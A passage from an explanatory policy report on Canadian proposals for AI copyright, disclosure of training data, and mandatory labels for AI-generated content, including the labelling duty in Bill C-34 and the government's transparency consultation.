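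Stephanie Enders of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute agreed that full transparency would sometimes be difficult, but described two kinds of documents that could help, which some companies already publish. "Model cards" describe a model's origin and its developers' choices, and "data sheets" record a dataset's owner and origin. The government could start by standardizing these documents, but it would have to add the names of sources if the aim is licensing.

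Motion Picture Association-Canada supported transparency but asked for a narrow rule. It warned that tracking and disclosing materials could be a significant burden for creators who use AI tools developed with their own or licensed content. Exempting a studio that trains a tool on its own films would not harm authors. The case for exempting licensed material is less clear, because owners could use a list of the training material to check that the licence covers everything the studio used.

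### Would AI-generated content get copyright?

In Recommendation 1(a), the committee asked the government to ensure that the Copyright Act "applies to AI-generated content in order to guarantee copyright protection". Taken literally, this would give copyright protection to a song made from a one-line prompt, though the committee didn't say whether the user or the AI company would own the copyright. If users owned it, someone who generated 10,000 songs could collect royalties on them and sue people who copied them.

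Witnesses from the creative industries largely opposed extending copyright to machine-generated output. Arezki Raab of Copibec said the law protects works created by human beings. Travis Croken of the Canadian Authors Association told the committee that a machine needs no incentive to create, and that reserving copyright for people would help them keep the income from their work. The committee wrote in its conclusion that witnesses rejected the extension. It would be odd for the committee to recommend the opposite two pages later without giving a reason.

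The committee may have meant that AI output should be subject to the Copyright Act when it copies a human work, which would fit Recommendation 1's opening words about protecting artists' property. The Act already forbids copying a substantial part of a protected work, whatever tool the copier uses, but it is unclear about who is responsible. Croken asked whether the author, the publisher or the AI developer would be liable if an AI-written novel copied another author's book. A rule on liability could be useful, even if Geist is right that AI output rarely comes close enough to a source to infringe.

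Even under this second reading, a consent requirement would not cover some of what upset the witnesses. Copyright doesn't protect an artist's general style or the sound of a voice, so the fake albums that Tania Kontoyanni described might not infringe anyone's copyright if the songs were new. Chip Sutherland suggested a "personality right" for such cases, similar to one in the United States. The committee mentioned his idea in its report but did not recommend it.

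A third possibility is that the committee wanted to guarantee copyright for artists who use AI as a tool, and wrote "AI-generated" when it meant "AI-assisted". That would fit Recommendation 11, which deals with how much human intervention an AI-assisted work needs to qualify for copyright. The second reading fits the testimony better, but the wording supports neither well. The government should probably ask the committee what it meant before drafting anything.

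Canada's general test for originality also comes from *CCH*. The author must have used skill and judgment, and the work can't be the result of a purely mechanical exercise. Maryse Beaulieu of Copibec thought this kind of test was enough, and said that content created only with AI isn't protected. Someone who types "a sad country song about Moncton" has probably not used skill and judgment to compose the melody. If she writes the lyrics herself, she should own the lyrics, but perhaps not the tune. Her rights are much less clear if she tries 300 prompts, picks the best eight results and rearranges them into one song.

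The Directors Guild of Canada acknowledged this difficulty and asked the Department of Canadian Heritage to commission a study. The committee instead gave the job to the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence. The council could suggest a threshold, but only Parliament or the courts could make it law.

Neal McDougall, who had warned about companies adding a person just to obtain copyright, wanted a high threshold. Kearney warned against defining authorship too narrowly. Her company's software adapts a video game's content as people play, and she feared that a blanket restriction would hold back interactive work before it matured. A designer who writes the rules for such a game has used skill and judgment, even though people didn't write every line that a player sees.

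The threshold for copyright could also affect the labels. If the government used the same threshold for Recommendation 3, a company that added just enough human work to a generated song would both gain a copyright and avoid the visible label. With separate tests, a song could have copyright in its human-written lyrics and still carry a label for its AI-generated music and singing.

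## What has the federal government done about labels and copyright?

By early December 2026, the federal government had proposed one mandatory labelling rule, for social media, in Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, and had asked the public whether Canada needs broader rules. It does not appear to have proposed requiring consent for AI training, or any other change to the Copyright Act that would settle the dispute between Geist and the creators' groups.

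### What existed before the committee's report

In 2023 the government launched a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI. The code recommends that developers provide a reliable, free way to detect what their systems generate, according to the government's consultation paper on transparency. Signatories also commit to clearly identifying AI systems that people could mistake for humans. A detection tool helps a journalist or a platform check a suspicious file, but the audience sees no notice unless someone runs the check and adds one.

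The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, could have made something similar compulsory. Amendments the government proposed in November 2023 would have required developers of general-purpose systems to make their best efforts to let the public recognize AI output, unaided or with free software. A hidden watermark and a free checking tool would probably have satisfied this rule, so it would not have guaranteed the visible labels in Recommendation 3. Bill C-27 died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, before MPs adopted the amendments.

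### Has the government answered the committee?

The government was due to respond formally by 12 August 2026. It appears not to have published a response by early December, so there is no official answer to Recommendation 1 on copyright or to Recommendations 3 and 4 on labels.

A government response might not have settled much. In January 2026 the government answered the committee's first three reports of this Parliament. *Government Response to CHPC Report #1* addresses the report on what the committee called "intimidation and subversion tactics" by tech giants. The culture minister, Marc Miller, signed all three responses. Geist (2026) writes in *Government Reveals Digital Policy Priorities in Trio of Responses* that they sidestepped some of the legislative reforms the committee had recommended and suggested little interest in broad liability rules for platforms.

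Less than five months later, Miller introduced Bill C-34, which would impose many legal duties on large platforms and create a new regulator for them. Because the government proposed legislation on a related subject so soon after being vague with a committee, its silence on the labels is only weak evidence that it has rejected them.

### The national AI strategy and copyright

The government launched its national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, seven weeks after the committee presented its report. It had consulted the public and a 28-member expert task force in October 2025, the month the heritage hearings began, and received more than 11,300 public responses and 32 reports from the task force.

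In the strategy, the government promised to work on AI transparency so that Canadians can better understand when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at AI-generated content, but it did not promise labels. It later wrote that the strategy "does not predetermine the outcomes" of that work. More definite commitments include $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute and a certification program for trustworthy AI systems. Certification might help businesses choose a chatbot, but it wouldn't help listeners identify AI-generated songs.

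None of the strategy's six pillars is about copyright. They cover protection and democracy, skills, business adoption, Canadian-controlled AI infrastructure, Canadian companies and international partnerships. Creators' groups had spent much of the previous autumn telling MPs about unlicensed copying, so the omission must have disappointed them. But the strategy also did not propose the exception for text and data mining that many of them feared.

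In 2025 the federal government published a summary of comments from its consultation on copyright and generative AI, its third consultation relating to AI, according to Cassels. AI companies argued in that consultation that training does not violate copyright, CFJC Today reported.

The closest thing to an official position on copyright appears in the same March 2026 story about the culture minister's call for a "serious conversation" on AI and news media. In it, a speaker, presumably Miller, says that current copyright law "does and should protect" people who create material and that they need proper compensation. Creators can take this as support for their view that the Act already protects them. It sounds less like support for a new consent requirement, since the speaker was defending the current law. OpenAI could also agree that the Act protects creators and still argue that it permits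 training, so the remark doesn't settle the main legal question.

### What did the transparency consultation ask?

Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, opened the promised consultation on 23 July 2026, and it ran until 23 September. In the announcement, Solomon said that Canadians need to know "when content has been generated or altered by AI" (Government of Canada, 2026). The consultation covered AI-generated content, conversations with AI systems, information about how developers build those systems, serious incidents, and AI agents, which can take actions such as making purchases for a user.

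According to the Government of Canada's consultation paper, Canada does not currently require companies that develop or deploy generative AI to disclose AI-generated content. Ontario has a narrower rule that requires employers under its jurisdiction to tell job applicants when they use AI to screen them. Parliament recently passed Bill C-16, on non-consensual sexualized deepfakes, and Bill C-25, on AI-enabled election misinformation. Both laws target harmful outcomes, in line with Recommendation 8.

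The paper is more careful than the committee was about the line between AI-generated and AI-assisted content. It gives four examples:

- a smartphone photo that the phone's own AI processes before saving it
- an article that a journalist drafts with AI and then substantially rewrites
- a real photograph that a designer alters with AI tools
- a song in which a musician sings over an AI-generated backing track

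The government didn't say which of these count as AI-generated, but noted that the answer may depend on the label's purpose. A label could tell people whenever AI was involved, or only help them identify content that misrepresents reality. The musician's song would need a label for the first purpose but might not for the second, since the singing is real and nobody is deceived about an event. In Recommendations 3 and 4, the committee leaned towards the first purpose without explaining why the second wasn't enough.

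The duty to label could fall on AI companies, which can mark content when their systems generate it, on platforms, which can label it when people see it, or on both. A notice can be a single word or can open into details about how the creator used AI. The paper lists new legislation, technical standards, research funding, voluntary guidance and public education as possible tools. It also mentions procurement rules that would require transparency from companies that want to sell to the government. These would reach only suppliers, but might be quicker than a new law. The government could also start labelling its own AI-generated publications, which would carry out a small part of Recommendation 3.

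The paper warns that people may ignore labels that appear everywhere, or assume that unlabelled content is authentic. The experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues supports the second concern. The paper also warns that a system that tracks where a file came from could help someone identify the person who made or published it. For example, it could expose someone who anonymously posts a video of police misconduct after using AI to blur the faces.

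On AI-generated content, the government asked four sets of questions:

1. Would people trust what they see online more if they could tell whether AI made it, and for which kinds of content does this matter most?
2. Which methods would help most, such as visible marks, hidden watermarks, disclaimers or provenance metadata?
3. Should developers, the companies that deploy AI, or others be responsible?
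4. Are current practices and laws good enough, and if not, what should the government do?

The first question is easy to answer yes to, as were the surveys about music labels. The fourth is more useful because the government needs to know what a rule would add to the marks companies already use. The committee had answered that question in April by asking for a mandatory label. Three months later, the government treated the need for one as an open question and said only that the feedback would inform its next steps.

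The consultation also touched on Recommendation 1(b), which calls for disclosure of training sources. The paper notes that developers rarely publish detailed lists of their training data and have no widely adopted standard for doing so. The government asked how to balance transparency, including about training data, against the protection of confidential business information. It did not ask whether developers should need creators' consent, the subject of Recommendation 1(c), but supporters of that recommendation could still write in because the government welcomed comments on related issues.

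### Should every use of AI need a label?

*Advancing AI transparency*, part of the Canadian Bar Association's recommendations for the national AI strategy, argues for a proportionate, risk-based approach "rather than labelling every use of AI". This conflicts with the broadest reading of the committee's proposals, under which even a corrected machine translation or an AI-assisted sound mix would need a label.

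The risk-based approach is attractive because uses of AI carry such different risks. The consultation paper describes an Ottawa couple who lost a significant sum in 2023 after following the advice in a deepfake video that promoted a fraudulent investment. A warning on that video could have helped them a great deal. Thousands of notices that newspapers had used AI to check spelling would do almost no good, and they could make people less likely to read the warning on the next fake investment video.

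The people behind the riskiest content, such as fraudsters, are the least likely to obey a law that requires labels. A risk-based rule therefore needs someone else, usually a platform, to find and label their posts. But labels on social media would not stop some common kinds of AI-powered fraud. In a KPMG survey cited by the government, nearly three-quarters of the large Canadian businesses that responded had lost between 1% and 5% of their annual profits to such fraud, and two of the most common attacks were fake documents and phone calls that impersonated executives.

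"Risk" also needs a definition. A synthetic song by an invented band is unlikely to cost a listener any money, so a rule limited to fraud and physical danger would not cover it, though many artists and listeners would still want a label. A rule could cover such songs by treating deception about who performed them as a harm in itself, but for music, it would then be close to Recommendation 3.

### The labelling duty in Bill C-34

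Miller introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026). The bill would create a Digital Safety Act and a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to enforce it. The labelling duty is a small part of the bill, and most of the public argument has been about the age limit of 16 for social media accounts.

The duty would apply only to "regulated" social media services. A social media service is a website or app whose primary purpose is to help users communicate by sharing content, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). It is regulated if it has more users than a threshold set by regulation, or if cabinet designates it. Private messages are exempt. The bill does not name the platforms it covers, although the largest are obvious candidates (Geist, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026).

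The content must also fit the bill's definition of "synthetic content" (quoted in Sookman, 2026), which covers sound recordings and images that depict a person, object, place, entity or event and that people would probably mistake for authentic recordings. They can be made "by electronic or mechanical means", including with AI software. Sookman considers the definition broad. But platforms would have to label synthetic content only if it meets further criteria set by regulation, and only where labelling is reasonable. Those criteria could narrow the duty a lot, for instance by excluding films or obvious jokes.

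Platforms would also have to label harmful posts if they have reasonable grounds to believe that bots amplified them. A hateful message that a person wrote without AI would need this label if bots spread it, so the label would not show who or what made a post.

It is less clear how hard a platform would have to look for synthetic content. The bill would require "adequate" measures. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, services would need to identify and label certain AI-generated content "to the best of their ability", which suggests they couldn't simply wait for users to declare it. In the September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms left many files unlabelled even though software could read their marks. The Commission would have to decide whether measures that produce a result like that are adequate.

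The Commission could impose a penalty on a platform of up to $10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million. If the company ignored an order from the Commission to fix its labels, it could be prosecuted and fined up to 5% of its revenue, which in this example would be $500 million. A company could defend itself by showing that it had taken proper care. This defence seems necessary for labels, because no platform can recognize every AI-generated file.

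### How much of Recommendation 3 would the bill carry out?

The bill would do little about the songs and books that witnesses described to the committee. It would probably not cover Spotify, where listeners found the Velvet Sundown, because Spotify's primary purpose is playing music, not communication between users. The government noted in the July consultation paper that AI tracks imitating prominent musicians now reach millions of listeners on streaming platforms, but its bill, introduced in June, would probably not require those platforms to label them.

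The supposed biographies of Mark Carney would not need a label either, because the definition of synthetic content leaves out text and an online bookshop isn't a social media service. Broadcasters, museums and public institutions, all of which could fall under Recommendation 3, would not have to label synthetic content in their own programs, exhibitions and websites.

The same work could need a label in one place and not in another. An audiobook in a cloned voice would probably count as synthetic content if someone posted it on a large video platform, but a shop selling the same recording would not have to label it. A realistic AI song could raise the same problem if its creator posted a clip on TikTok and the full version on Spotify. Listeners who want to know what they are hearing would reasonably find this arbitrary.

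Yet the bill is broader than Recommendation 3 in one useful way. Its definition isn't limited to AI, so it could cover a fake video made with ordinary editing software. It also has no exemption for content that a person helped to make, so a convincing fake counts as synthetic content however much work a person put in. The government has avoided the most difficult gap in the committee's proposal by asking whether the result would mislead people, which matters more than how much AI was used.

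This does very little to fulfil Recommendation 4. It would not give a songwriter a standard way to record that she used AI only for the backing track, or require platforms to preserve the metadata in her file. If viewers could mistake her video for an authentic recording, it might need the same label as a fully AI-generated one.

Bill C-34 also puts the duty on different companies from those covered by the EU's Article 50. It would make platforms add labels without requiring AI developers to mark anything. The two approaches could work quite well together, because Google and OpenAI already mark their images and a platform in Canada could read those marks without any new Canadian duty on the developers. But Canada would be relying on foreign rules and company policies. If a developer marked its output only where the law required it, platforms would have to depend more on detectors and users'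 honesty.

A second law could fill this gap, and the consultation paper discusses marking by developers as one possibility. The government could then use the EU's technical requirements where possible to avoid adding another format.

### When could the labels begin?

The heritage committee, which asked for mandatory labels, is now studying Bill C-34 and has a chance to change the government's version. MPs debated the bill in the House in October, and the committee then planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). By 5 December, only one day of public testimony remained, and amendments were due in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

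Miller told the committee that he was open to amendments. MediaPolicy.ca wrote that ministers always say this and rarely mean it. It expects him to decide which opposition amendments to take seriously, because the Liberals now have a majority. The committee could still ask for a clearer labelling duty, perhaps one that requires platforms to read common metadata and watermarks. The committee would have more trouble extending the duty to bookshops or broadcasters, since House rules generally limit amendments to the scope MPs approved at second reading.

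Labels have not been a priority in the debate so far. Geist's opening remarks to the committee on 1 December dealt with the age limit, online hate and the number of decisions the bill leaves for later. He does not oppose the labelling duty, which he called "a useful transparency-focused measure" in June (Geist, 2026).

Geist's objection to unfinished rules does apply to the labels. He counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to others, 19 to cabinet and 31 to a Commission that does not exist yet. The criteria for synthetic content will also come later, so MPs may vote on the labelling duty without knowing whether it covers a realistic song, a film trailer or only deepfakes of real people. There is a fair argument for leaving technical details to regulation, because file formats and watermarks change faster than Parliament can amend a law. That argument is weaker for leaving out which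 kinds of content need a label, since those don't depend on the technology.

Jacob Mantle, a Conservative MP, told the House that the government itself estimated it would take 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the regulator and have it make rules or issue guidance, Geist reported. If Parliament passed the bill in the spring of 2027 and the estimate proved correct, platforms might not have to label anything until between the spring and autumn of 2028, when China's labelling rules would be about three years old.

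### A council on AI and culture

On 19 November 2026 the government named a 14-member Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and Culture. This went further than the heritage committee's Recommendations 5 and 6, which asked for at least two members from the cultural community on the existing Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and a working group on culture within that council.

A council of 14 can represent more of the cultural sector than two people could. Musicians, translators and game designers have different problems with AI, and creators disagree about how much of it to use. But the committee wanted cultural members to take part when the main council advised on general AI policy. A separate council is easier to leave out of those discussions, particularly on issues such as training data, where culture is only one of several interests. The government could reduce this problem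 by also appointing two cultural members to the main council, as the committee recommended.

The new arrangement also makes it less clear who should work out how much human involvement an AI-assisted work needs for copyright. In Recommendation 11, the committee gave that job to the main council, "including the two additional members from the cultural community". The culture council may know more about how artists work and the main council more about the technology, but if both took up the question, the government could get conflicting advice.
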